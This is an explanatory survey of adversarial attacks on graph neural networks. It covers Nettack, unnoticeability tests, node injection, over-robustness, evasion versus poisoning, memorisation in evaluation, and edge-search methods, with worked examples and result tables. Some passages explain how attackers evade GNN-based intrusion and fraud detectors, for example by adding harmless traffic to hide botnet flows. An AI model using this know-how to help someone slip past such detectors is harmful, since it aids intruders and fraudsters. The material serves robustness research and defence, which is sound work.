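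Without this test, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks, although no paper in that class contained the word. With the test, it added words such as "bayesian" and "inference". These are less conspicuous, but one would also expect them in a paper on probabilistic models, another of the classes, so a change can pass the test and still make the paper look as if it belongs to a different subject.

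### What the tests miss

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that the degree test has a similar weakness. If an attacker deletes an edge between two neural-network papers and another between two genetic-algorithm papers, then joins each neural-network paper to a different genetic-algorithm paper, all four papers keep their degrees and Λ is exactly zero. Repeating this swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing the degree distribution.

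The test also did not significantly reduce the damage from attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, so the paper concludes that attacks should always respect it. One could equally conclude that the test rules out few harmful changes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* omits the test on the grounds that the degree distribution is only one arbitrary way to tell two graphs apart.

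Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four measures of how noticeable an attack is, using Cora. Two compare degree distributions, one compares how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and one compares how similar nodes are to their neighbours. Jo and colleagues generated four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed and kept those that disturbed a given measure least. Scores on the four measures fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack became at most two percentage points less effective. In a second experiment, none of the measures detected such an attack until the added edges exceeded 10% of the original ones. That experiment used the conventional 5% significance level, so it does not show that Nettack's much stricter threshold would miss as much.

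Jo and colleagues propose training a model to score how likely it is that an attacker added each edge, because statistics for the whole graph can hide a few bad edges. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) raises a more basic objection for attacks made before training. A defender who has the original graph can train on it, and one who does not has nothing to compare the altered graph with.

### Injected nodes and the homophily constraint

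An attacker who cannot alter existing accounts may still be able to open new ones. Chen and colleagues allow the attacker to inject a limited number of nodes, each with between one and b edges. The new nodes' features must lie between the smallest and largest values in the original data, and all the original edges stay in place.

In a linear GNN with fixed weights, the best injection attack provably does at least as much damage as the best edge-flip attack, with an equal or smaller budget. The proof replaces each inserted edge between u and v with a new node w linked to both. The attacker can choose w's features to affect u as the edge would have, then adjust them to do more harm. Part of the injection attack's advantage comes from counting an added node and an edge flip as one change each, although a node can bring several edges with it.

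As w's features are adjusted, they also become less like u's, which makes the new nodes easy to spot. Chen and colleagues measured this with a version of homophily that needs no labels, namely the cosine similarity between a node's features and the degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Suppose a defender removes every edge between nodes no more similar than the least similar linked pair in the original graph. Chen and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that injection then does no more damage than the edge flips it replaced.

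They therefore propose a constraint called homophily unnoticeability, under which the distribution of this similarity across the graph may shift only by a set amount. Enforcing it strictly would be useless to the attacker, since deleting every edge that breaks the rule would delete all the injected ones. Instead, the attacker minimises

attack loss − λ × average homophily of the injected nodes

where a lower attack loss means more damage, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to blending in.

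The constraint restricts edge flips much less because they barely change the similarity distribution, as Gosch and colleagues note in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. An attacker can link a target to nodes from another class that have similar features, which keeps the target's homophily high even though most of its neighbours may now belong to the other class.

### When the right answer changes

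All these limits are meant to ensure that the node still belongs to its original class after the attack, so that a different prediction is a mistake. Gosch and colleagues argue that the limits often don't ensure this. If an attacker replaces most of a node's neighbours, the evidence may favour another class, and a model that still makes its original prediction would be wrong.

To test this, they needed graphs for which the best possible answer is known, so they generated them with a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe for random graphs with features. It assigns each node to one of two classes by a coin toss and draws the node's features from a bell curve centred on its class. It then links two nodes with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they do not. With 1,000 nodes, this gives each node about as many same-class and different-class neighbours as in Cora.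 K is the distance between the centres of the two classes, in standard deviations, so a larger K makes the features more informative.

Because we know the recipe, we also know the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class given all the evidence. Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by p/q = 4.2. If a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, the odds from its neighbours alone are 4.2² to 1, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Adding two neighbours from B makes the odds even, and adding a third makes B more probable. For a typical node, the features also multiply the odds in favour of the true class, by about 1.6 when K = 1, which is less than the effect of one neighbour, and by about 90 when K = 3, which is slightly more than the effect of three.

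Gosch and colleagues linked test nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the Bayes classifier changed its answer:

| K | Bayes accuracy, features only | Bayes accuracy, features and edges | Answer changed by 1 edge | By 3 edges | By as many edges as the node's degree | By degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
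| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The last column corresponds to Nettack's budget. When K = 1, that budget is large enough to change the best answer for nearly every node.

They then distinguish two kinds of error on nodes that the model and the Bayes classifier label the same way in the original graph. In an adversarial example, changing the graph changes the model's label but not the Bayes classifier's. In an over-robust example, the model's label stays the same even though the Bayes classifier's changes. Over-robustness is the share of a model's measured robustness that comes from over-robust examples.

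With K = 0.5 and as many changes as the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Against Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Combining the GCN with label propagation reduced the share against the weak attack to 20.9%.

A model that ignores edges gets a perfect score on the usual measure of robustness. This casts some doubt on the 86% accuracy that a network without edges kept on PubMed throughout Nettack's attacks. If the new edges had really changed a paper's class, some of the network's unchanged predictions would have been wrong.

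It is unclear how much of this applies to real graphs. On Cora-ML, the weak attack typically needed more than ten changes to alter a GCN's prediction for a paper with a single edge. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust quarter of predictions are over-robust, but they cannot check because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for a citation network. Jo and colleagues raise the same objection to using the method in practice. The random graphs also lack the few very well-connected nodes found in many real networks, although Gosch and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second random-graph model that produces such nodes.

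Whether Gosch and colleagues' argument about over-robustness applies also depends on whether a node's links help determine its true class or are only evidence of it. The recipe sets a node's class before it draws any edges, so an edge that an attacker inserts later does not change the class. It changes only what an observer should believe about the class if they assume that all the edges arose naturally. Similarly, a paper on genetic algorithms is still about genetic algorithms after someone adds false citations to it, so a model that keeps its answer is right. But when an attacker takes over a social media account, what the account really is changes along with its links, and Gosch and colleagues use this as their example of where over-robustness would do harm.

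The problem may affect comparisons between models less than these percentages suggest. When Gosch and colleagues corrected for over-robustness on the random graphs, the models' ranking stayed the same under strong attacks but could change under weak ones.

### What a real attacker can do

Galli and colleagues start from the actual situation of an attacker who has broken into a computer on a company's network and wants to avoid detection. In their graph, the nodes are network endpoints, and each edge is a flow, a record of one communication between two endpoints. The detector labels each flow as harmless or malicious, so it classifies edges rather than nodes. It combines the representations of the nodes at either end of the edge, and these representations still depend on the nodes' neighbours.

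The attacker can send harmless traffic from the compromised computer to others, send more malicious traffic, or bring in new endpoints, but cannot delete flows the network has already recorded or edit the features the detector computes from them. Being unable to delete flows may not limit the attacker much, because deletions were weak attacks in the experiments on citation networks.

Adding harmless traffic was generally the most effective way to evade detection. The standard detector caught every flow from a botnet called Menti in the unaltered test data, but an average of 2.7% after the attacker added between one and 20 harmless flows. Adding a few malicious flows often helped the attacker too, but adding many made the attack easier to detect because they formed a more recognisable pattern. New endpoints had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.

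Edge counts and degree tests are poor measures of what a network intruder can do. The intruder can easily add a few connections, but taking over another computer may be hard, and all the traffic has to follow network protocols without disrupting the intrusion. The true class also remains clear, because a malicious flow is still malicious whatever else the computer sends.

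## How evasion at test time differs from poisoning before training

An intruder who adds harmless traffic to hide from a running detector is carrying out an evasion attack, because the graph changes while the detector's weights stay the same. If the company later retrains the detector on its recorded traffic, the added traffic becomes training data and the same attack becomes poisoning. Evasion and poisoning can therefore involve the same edges, and they differ in whether the defender trains the model before or after the change. The timing affects how an attacker should choose the edges, how much damage those edges do, and what we can learn about a defence from an experiment.

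### The two optimisation problems

Let G be the original graph with its features, Φ(G) the perturbation set, and Ĝ any graph in that set. The model f has weights θ. L_train is its loss on the labelled nodes, and L_atk is the attack loss, which here is higher the more the model errs on the target nodes. An evasion attack solves

maximise L_atk( f_θ(Ĝ) ) over Ĝ in Φ(G), where θ minimises L_train( f_θ(G) )

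and a poisoning attack solves

maximise L_atk( f_θ(Ĝ) ) over Ĝ in Φ(G), where θ minimises L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) )

Evasion and poisoning differ only in which graph the training loss uses. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* therefore treats both as one problem, in which the training graph is either the original graph G (evasion) or the perturbed graph Ĝ (poisoning).

This small difference makes poisoning much harder to compute. In an evasion attack, the weights are constants, so the attacker can test a candidate edge by running the trained model once. In a poisoning attack, every candidate graph has its own best weights, so an exact test of one edge requires training a new model. This is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. In the linear formula for a GCN, evasion changes only Â², whereas poisoning also changes the class scores, C = XW.

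A variant of the toy graph shows what the attacker gains from this. The numbers on the nodes are now features, and the model learns a single weight w. It averages the features of a node and its neighbours, multiplies the average by w, and predicts class A if the result is positive. The only labelled node is the target, which has label A. On the original graph its average is 0.47, so training makes w positive. If an attacker links the target to two nodes at −1 before training, the average becomes −0.12, and training has to make w negative to fit the label. The model now classifies the target correctly, but every distant node with a positive average switches from A to B, even though its edges haven't changed. If the attacker added the same two links after training, the target's prediction would switch to B and the distant nodes' predictions would stay the same.

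A real GCN has thousands of weights and more than one labelled node, so two edges will rarely have such a large effect. But the example shows that a poisoning attacker can change a prediction from outside the target's receptive field. The attacker can also change labels, which would have no effect after training because a trained GCN does not use them to make predictions.

The attack loss depends on the classes of the test nodes, which the attacker usually doesn't know. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) points out that an attacker therefore cannot optimise the poisoning objective directly. One workaround is to use predicted classes instead.

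Papers also differ on which graph the poisoned model classifies. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, the model makes its predictions on the altered graph that it trained on. *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024) defines training-time poisoning as causing errors on clean test graphs. If the attack also alters the test graph, the paper classes it as a special type of poisoning called a backdoor attack. A single citation network usually has no separate test graph, so most experiments follow the first convention.

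### The objection from transductive learning

Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that the distinction between evasion and poisoning fits node classification poorly. It suits tasks such as image recognition, where the training and test data are separate. In the transductive setting, training uses the test nodes' features and edges, so an attacker who changes them also changes the training data. They considered it unrealistic to assume that the model's weights stay fixed, so they defined their attack by the bi-level problem and treated evasion as a simpler variant.

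Semi-supervised node classification usually ends once the trained model has predicted the nodes' classes, as when Kipf and Welling trained a GCN on Cora and read off the predicted classes of all the papers. An evasion attack requires someone to change the graph after training and the defender to run the old model on it again. Gosch and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that this is, strictly speaking, an inductive setting in which only the attacker's changes are new.

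| | Transductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The defender trains on the clean graph, test nodes included. The attacker then changes that graph. | The defender trains without the test nodes. They join the graph later, and the attacker changes the enlarged graph. |
| Poisoning | The attacker changes the graph, test nodes included. The defender trains on it and classifies the same nodes. | The attacker changes the training graph before the test nodes join it. |

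Many studies mix the two problems by choosing which edges to change using a model with fixed weights, then testing those changes on a retrained model. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, say that Zügner and colleagues' poisoning experiments did this. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, criticized the same shortcut in early work on GCNs because such an attack ignores how training will change the weights.

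The shortcut at least allows a direct comparison between evasion and poisoning. Ngo and colleagues choose the edges to alter for a target once, record the trained model's prediction on the altered graph, then retrain on that graph and record the new prediction. The same edges often did more harm after retraining, though some of the difference may come from retraining itself, because every target was a node that the first model had classified correctly.

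### Where the definitions are hard to apply

Label propagation has no weights to train, so the training step drops out of the optimisation problems for evasion and poisoning, and the two become identical. In a chain of four papers whose ends are labelled 1 and 0, the second paper scores 2/3. If an attacker links it to the paper labelled 0, its score falls to 0.4 and its class changes. This attack can't be classed as either evasion or poisoning, because there is no training for it to come before or after.

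Researchers have nevertheless used both names. Liu and colleagues changed the labels or features of the labelled examples and called this poisoning. Their method builds the graph from the features, giving the edge between examples i and j the weight exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), so changing an example's features also changes its edges. They used a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 50 of the 50,000 examples labelled. Flipping two of those labels raised the error to about 50%, no better than guessing.

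Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, changed edges and described the aim as evading detection. Their main target was a relative of label propagation called linearised loopy belief propagation (LinLBP). It gives known fraudsters a positive starting score, known honest users an equally large negative one and everyone else zero. It then repeats the update

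p ← q + wAp

where q holds the starting scores, p the current scores, and w is one fixed weight for all edges. A user whose final score is negative counts as honest. In many of the tests, the attack raised the share of the attacker's nodes that LinLBP missed from 0 to above 90%.

The formal definitions allow either attack to be called evasion or poisoning. For methods like these, it is more informative to say whether the attacker changed labels, features or edges.

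The distinction between evasion and poisoning matters again when a method learns something from the graph. Wang and Gong also discuss joint weight learning and propagation (JWP), which learns a separate weight for each edge. They considered JWP hard to attack directly because the effect of a new edge depends on weights that JWP relearns after the edge is added. They instead chose edges that misled LinLBP, and these edges also worked against JWP.

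*GNNBleed* (2023), a study of attacks that reveal private edges, describes a service whose provider trains a GNN on a base graph and then applies it to a graph that changes weekly, daily, hourly or in real time. An attacker with an ordinary account can add edges by making transactions or interacting with other users. Adding these edges is evasion while the model's weights stay fixed. If the provider later retrains on the accumulated graph, the same edges poison the training data, even if the attacker does nothing more.

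Whether an edge counts as evasion or poisoning thus depends on the training run. This is clearest on graphs with timestamped edges, for which *LoReTTA* (2025) keeps the usual two definitions. An edge that an attacker adds on 3 March is evasion for a model trained on 1 March and poisoning for one trained on 1 April. The defender can protect the second model by finding and removing the edge before 1 April.

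Pre-trained models fit the definitions of evasion and poisoning much better. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that classify the nodes of a new graph without labels from it or further training. The models had learned from a large citation network, a network of online products, or both, and the test graphs shared no nodes or classes with those networks. The weights are fixed, so changing the new graph can only be evasion. To poison such a model, an attacker would have to alter the graphs used for pre-training.

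A model can be vulnerable to changes in a graph even if it never trained on that graph. Changing edges reduced the accuracy of models that predict with a GNN by an average of 18.4% of its original value, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 49%. For two groups of models that pass information about the graph to an LLM, the average reductions were 3.1% and 2.5%, although rewriting the nodes' text reduced their accuracy by about 20%. A pre-trained model that took some labelled nodes of the new graph as input would be more like label propagation, because a false label could cause errors even if the model's weights were fixed.

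### Comparing evasion and poisoning directly

Erdogan and colleagues compared evasion and poisoning under the same budget and combined them. They used Cora and CiteSeer in both the transductive and inductive settings, and PubMed only in the transductive setting. They used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and 10% of all nodes for testing. The attacker could insert or delete edges, up to 5% of the number in the graph, and tried to reduce accuracy over the whole test set.

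All the attacks used versions of PR-BCD, a method that searches for harmful edges by following gradients through random portions of the adjacency matrix. The poisoning version also takes account of how the changes affect training. For the combined attack, which Erdogan and colleagues call symbiotic, the attacker spends half the budget before training and half after it. These are the average accuracies of a GCN over ten runs:

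| Dataset and setting | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transductive | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Cora, inductive | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| CiteSeer, transductive | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| CiteSeer, inductive | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| PubMed, transductive | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the transductive experiments on Cora and CiteSeer, poisoning did about as much damage as evasion. In the inductive experiments, evasion was just as effective, but the GCN lost only seven points on Cora and five on CiteSeer under poisoning. An attacker who acts before the test nodes arrive cannot give them false neighbours, and can only damage the learned weights or the parts of the graph that the test nodes will later join.

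This suggests that much of the harm from transductive "poisoning" had little to do with training. The false edges around the test nodes were still present when the GCN made its predictions, and they would have distorted the averages whatever weights it had learned. Zügner and colleagues' objection therefore applies to how results are interpreted as well as to the definitions. A transductive poisoning figure includes harm to both the weights and the neighbourhoods, and only an inductive experiment begins to separate the two.

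PubMed is the exception, since poisoning did far more damage there than evasion even though the setting was transductive. The combined attack reduced the GCN's accuracy to 0.03. Guessing among PubMed's three classes would score about 0.33, so the attack evidently led the GCN to wrong classes as well as removing useful information. Other models did somewhat better under the combined attack, with accuracies of 0.08 for GPRGNN, 0.09 for APPNP and 0.20 for GAT.

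Combining the attacks did not always help. On Cora in the transductive setting, evasion alone reduced a GAT to 0.22, while the combined attack reduced it only to 0.29. An ideal combined attack that could divide its budget freely would never do worse than evasion alone, because it could spend the whole budget after training. The weaker results come from splitting the budget equally between the two attacks and from the difficulty of finding the best edges.

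Erdogan and colleagues tried two ways of planning the combined attack. The sequential version poisons the graph without accounting for the later evasion attack. The joint version simulates that attack at every step to choose poison that makes it more effective. The joint version did better more often, but the differences were usually within one standard error. On PubMed, for example, it left the GCN at 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the sequential version. Poison chosen without regard to the later attack can still help it by causing some nodes to be misclassified outright and narrowing the margins of others.

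### Why the size of the test set matters

How evasion compares with poisoning depends partly on how many nodes the attacker has to mislead. Erdogan and colleagues kept the budget at 5% and varied the size of the test set. When the test set was a very small share of the nodes, every attack reduced accuracy to zero. As it grew, evasion became much less effective on all three datasets, while poisoning and the combined attack weakened less, especially on PubMed.

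The receptive field explains the loss of effect, because an edge added after training affects only nearby nodes and an evasion attacker has to spread the budget over the test nodes. In the main experiments, counting each link once, 5% of the edges came to about 264 changes for 271 test nodes on Cora and about 2,200 for 1,970 on PubMed. Both budgets allowed roughly one change per test node, and evasion left the GCN at 0.41 on both datasets. On the standard Cora test set of 1,000 papers, the same budget would allow only about one change for every four test nodes.

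A poisoning attacker can also concentrate on the labelled nodes. PubMed has only 60 of these, so the budget would allow about 37 changes for each, compared with about two on Cora, which has 140 labelled nodes and a smaller graph. Erdogan and colleagues likewise attribute the severe damage on PubMed to its low share of labelled nodes, which lets an attacker block the flow of label information to the rest of the graph. Setting the budget as a percentage of the edges makes this worse as graphs grow, because the budget increases while the number of labelled nodes may not.

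The finding that evasion beats poisoning on Cora holds for a test set of 10% of the nodes, but might not hold for a larger one. Comparisons between papers that use different test sets can be misleading for the same reason.

### How a model can pass an evasion test by memory

Gosch and colleagues identified a more serious problem with transductive evasion experiments, which is that a model can get a perfect score simply by remembering the original graph. Their argument rests on a few assumptions that most such experiments meet:

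1. The training graph contains all the test nodes, with their true features and edges.
2. The attacker changes this graph only after training.
3. Nothing else changes. No new nodes arrive, and none of the existing ones gains a genuine edge.
4. The defender may keep anything from training, including a copy of the graph.

Given these assumptions, take any trained GNN f and add a step before it that discards whatever graph comes in and substitutes the stored one. The new model, f̃, makes the same predictions on every altered graph as f makes on the clean one:

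f̃(Ĝ) = f(G) for every Ĝ in Φ(G)

Gosch and colleagues' Proposition 1 follows at once. Write E(f) for the share of test nodes that f misclassifies on the clean graph, and E_adv(f) for the largest share that an attacker can make it misclassify. Then

E(f) = E(f̃) = E_adv(f̃)

The stored copy costs no accuracy, and no attack has any effect.

Proposition 2 extends this to adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked graphs so that it learns to withstand them. Finding weights that minimise E_adv is normally hard because every adjustment of the weights requires a new worst-case attack. The proposition shows that the transductive setting has an easy solution. An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so E_adv(f) is at least as large as E(f) for any weights. The lowest possible error under attack therefore cannot be below the lowest possible clean error. If we train f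 in the ordinary way to minimise its clean error and then add the stored graph, f̃ reaches that bound, so no adversarially trained version of f can do better.

Defending against evasion matters when the graph also changes legitimately, because the model must then respond to real changes without being misled by false ones. A model with a stored graph ignores both. Storing the graph would be a sensible defence if the graph never changed legitimately, but the defender could then keep the first set of predictions instead of running the model again.

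The stored copy also doesn't help against poisoning, since it would contain the attacker's edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* raises a related concern about adversarial training, which has to start from the clean graph. If an attacker has already changed the graph, the defender would train the model to keep its predictions stable around the poisoned version, which could reinforce the attack.

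### Did earlier defences rely on memory?

Gosch and colleagues argue that models using self-training were accidentally doing something similar to storing the graph, which nobody proposes as a serious defence. In self-training, a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a class for every unlabelled one. A second model then trains on all the nodes, treating these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as true labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model trains on the first model's predictions for those nodes, which were made from the clean graph.

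To see how much this mattered, they trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. They then attacked each version. Most of the improvement in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. They found the same pattern with other architectures, with a smaller training budget, and on the CiteSeer network.

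A second experiment came close to the perfect robustness of Proposition 1. Gosch and colleagues gave GPRGNN both kinds of training, with a training attack that could change as many edges as the graph contained. On Cora, it scored 82.0% on the clean graph and between 80.6% and 81.7% under four attacks that changed 100% of the edges. On CiteSeer, the most damaging of five such attacks reduced its accuracy from 71.8% to 71.0%. A GCN trained the same way on Cora lost accuracy rapidly as the attacks changed more edges.

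Unlike a GCN, GPRGNN can learn to ignore the edges. Here it did, and associated each node's features with that node's pseudo-label. The result on Cora is hard to explain otherwise. A network without edges reached only 55.1% there in Kipf and Welling's experiments, so a model that ignores the edges could hardly score 82% by learning general rules from 140 labels. It could do so by memorizing the pseudo-labels that an earlier model, which did use the edges, had assigned to each paper.

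The evidence from the first experiment is weaker than it looks, because self-training also helps when it cannot leak anything about the test nodes. In Gosch and colleagues' inductive experiments on Cora, the test nodes were absent from training. With a global budget of 25% and a local budget at each node, a GCN's accuracy under attack was 47.9% after normal training, 57.3% after self-training, and 58.3% after self-training and adversarial training together. Most of the gain again came from self-training, so some of the gain in the transductive experiments may also reflect real robustness. The behaviour of GPRGNN is much better evidence that a model can appear robust through memorisation.

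### Testing on nodes the model has not seen

Testing in the inductive setting solves this problem. Gosch and colleagues define the goal as the lowest expected error on new nodes over the graphs that might grow out of the training graph. A stored copy of the old graph has no edges for the new nodes, so neither proposition holds. The same definition covers completely new graphs and graphs whose existing nodes and edges change over time.

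In their own experiments, they used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and as many for validation, set aside another 10% of all nodes for testing, and kept the rest as unlabelled training nodes. Self-training then produces pseudo-labels only for nodes that are not in the test. Adversarial training still improved robustness under these conditions, most of all for GPRGNN, but an attack that changed 25% of the edges on Cora now reduced that model's accuracy from 79.9% to 66.3%. (Its training attack was also weaker than in the memorisation experiment, so not all of the difference is due to the new test nodes.)

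Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training, all of which used the transductive setting. Ngo and colleagues' May 2026 benchmark, with more than 453,000 training runs, still uses this setting. It trains on graphs that include the test nodes and reports results for both evasion and poisoning.

For ordinary models, this probably does little harm. A plain GCN cannot store a graph or ignore the edges it receives, and its training loss involves only the labelled nodes. Erdogan and colleagues found almost identical accuracies under evasion in the transductive and inductive settings, with 0.41 and 0.42 on Cora and 0.41 in both on CiteSeer. If memory protected the model, accuracy should be higher in the transductive setting.

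Ngo and colleagues' results for defended models are harder to interpret. On the homophilous graphs, defences reduced Nettack's average success from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion and from 53.6% to 23.6% for poisoning, so the defended models resisted poisoning better. If they had benefited from memorizing the clean graph, they should have resisted evasion better, because a poisoned model has no clean graph to memorize. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, a defence called RUNG did resist evasion better. A single edge chosen by the FGA attack changed its prediction for 1.9% of the targets before retraining (evasion) and 20.5% after retraining (poisoning).

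Memorisation could explain the result on Squirrel, but so could instability in training. If the retrained model would have misclassified some of the targets even on the clean graph, those errors are wrongly counted as successful poisoning. Retraining on the unaltered graph and counting the changed predictions would show how large this effect is. An inductive test is safer for any defence that uses the unlabelled nodes in training. Zhang and colleagues' tests of pre-trained models avoid the problem of memorisation, because those models were never trained on a clean version of the test graph.

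### Memorising labels is a different matter

Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, study something else under a similar name. They ask whether a GNN has memorised the label of an individual training node. Their score compares models trained with and without that node among the labelled examples:

M(v) = P(correct class for v, trained with v) − P(correct class for v, trained without v)

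If models get a node right 90% of the time when its label is in the training set and 20% of the time when it is not, then M is 0.7. The researchers count a node as memorised if M exceeds 0.5. Computing M for one node at a time would require many models, so in practice they replace a whole group of nodes with another.

They applied this measure to five synthetic graphs with features taken from Cora and homophily ratios from 0 to 1. The share of memorised nodes was highest when homophily was low and fell to zero when every edge joined nodes of the same class. On a homophilous graph, a node's neighbours usually indicate its class, so the model can predict the class without having seen the node's label. When the neighbours are uninformative, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to learn each node's label individually. Nodes whose labels differ from those of nodes with similar features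 were especially prone to memorisation.

Jamadandi and colleagues' experiments have no attacker and measure memorisation of training nodes' labels, whereas Gosch and colleagues are concerned with what a model retains about unlabelled test nodes. Adding a stored graph to a GNN makes it immune to transductive evasion but changes none of its predictions on the clean graph, so every node keeps the same memorisation score M. A low memorisation rate in Jamadandi and colleagues' sense is therefore no evidence that a model passed an evasion test without relying on a stored graph. The closest link between the two kinds of memorisation is GPRGNN's behaviour after self-training, because the labels it memorised were pseudo-labels for the test nodes.

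## How attacks find the edges that matter

Once a model's weights are fixed, testing one altered graph takes a single run of the model, but there are far too many altered graphs to test them all. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, and each pair is a possible edge flip. A budget of 5% of Cora's edges allows 271 flips, and the number of ways to choose 271 pairs from 3.7 million has more than 1,200 digits. Every attack therefore needs a shortcut. Defenders need attacks with good shortcuts too, because a model tested only against a poor attack can look far more robust than it is.

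### Why the search is hard

An attacker who can make small changes to continuous node features has an easier problem than one who must choose which edges to change. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the most harmful feature change in a GCN, assuming a linear attack loss, so the attacker can compute the change without a search. Its size at each node is proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting the self-loop. The formula does not apply to edges because they are either present or absent.

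The number of candidate edges also grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed has seven times as many papers as Cora but 53 times as many pairs, about 194 million. A citation graph with 111 million papers has about six quadrillion pairs.

Edge flips also interact, so an attacker can't test each one separately and combine the best ones. In the toy graph, two insertions together move the target to class B, but neither does so alone. An attacker who tested single edges and looked only at the predicted class would therefore see no reason to choose either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues showed that two flips that each reduce the error on their own can even increase it when combined.

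### How Nettack ranks every change

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, avoids most of this difficulty by replacing the GCN with its linear version, in which the class scores are Â²XW. This surrogate model is simple enough for Nettack to calculate the exact effect of every permitted change. The attack measures progress with the surrogate loss

Lₛ = (highest score of any other class at the target) − (score of the target's original class)

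which is the target's classification margin in the linear model with the sign reversed. The linear model misclassifies the target once Lₛ is above zero. The attack then works as follows:

1. Train the linear model on the clean graph and keep its weights W.
2. List every edge flip that involves a node the attacker controls and passes the test on the degree distribution.
3. Calculate what Lₛ would be after each of these flips.
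4. Do the same for every permitted change to a word.
5. Make the change with the highest Lₛ and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The toy graph shows how the ranking works. Its numbers are already differences between two class scores, so Lₛ is the target's final number with the sign reversed. The target has +0.2, its two neighbours have +0.6 each, and the attacker can use new nodes with −1 and no other edges. With two rounds of averaging by the GCN's own weights, the first step looks like this:

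| First change | Target's final number | Lₛ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Link the target to a node at −1 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Link one neighbour to a node at −1 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Delete one neighbour | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Nettack would link the target to a node at −1. A second such link raises Lₛ to +0.09, and the target's predicted class changes.

On a real graph, step 3 is only practical because Nettack does not recompute Â² for every candidate. The weight of node u in the target's score is a sum over the midpoints of two-step walks, divided by a factor that depends on the degrees of u and the target. Flipping the edge between m and n changes the degrees of only those two nodes, so at most two terms of the sum change, those with m or n as the midpoint. When the target in the toy graph gains its first new neighbour, for instance, the weight of an old neighbour goes from

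(1/3 + 1/2) / √6 = 0.34 to (1/4 + 1/2) / √8 = 0.27

This update takes the same time however large the graph is. Zügner and colleagues derived a similar shortcut for the degree test.

Word changes are even easier to evaluate than edge changes. In the linear model, adding word i to paper u raises Lₛ by the weight of u times the word's entry in W for the rival class minus its entry for the original class, with the subtraction done first. As long as the rival class stays the same, each word's effect is independent of the others.

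Nettack has two weaknesses. It chooses the best single change at each step, so it can miss a pair of changes that only work together. It also optimises against the linear model, but the defender uses a different one.

### What Nettack achieved

Zügner and colleagues tested whether the changes still worked on other models after retraining. They labelled 20% of the nodes, using half for training and half to decide when to stop training. From the nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 at random. They repeated this for five random splits of the data and limited the number of changes for each target to its degree plus two.

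The victims were a GCN, a column network (CLN), which is another neural network for graphs, and DeepWalk, which learns a representation of each node from random walks without using features or labels. PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs. The table gives the share of targets that each model still classified correctly after training on the altered graph:

| Graph and model | No attack | Nettack, direct | FGSM, direct | Random insertions | Nettack, influencer |
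|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML, CLN | 84% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |

The random attack links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. It fools a GCN on almost a third of the Cora-ML targets, partly because the budget lets the attacker add more false neighbours than the target has real ones. Choosing the edges carefully still makes a large difference, since Nettack leaves almost no target correctly classified with the same budget. Being able to change the target directly matters even more. When Nettack could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, it did less damage than the random attack.

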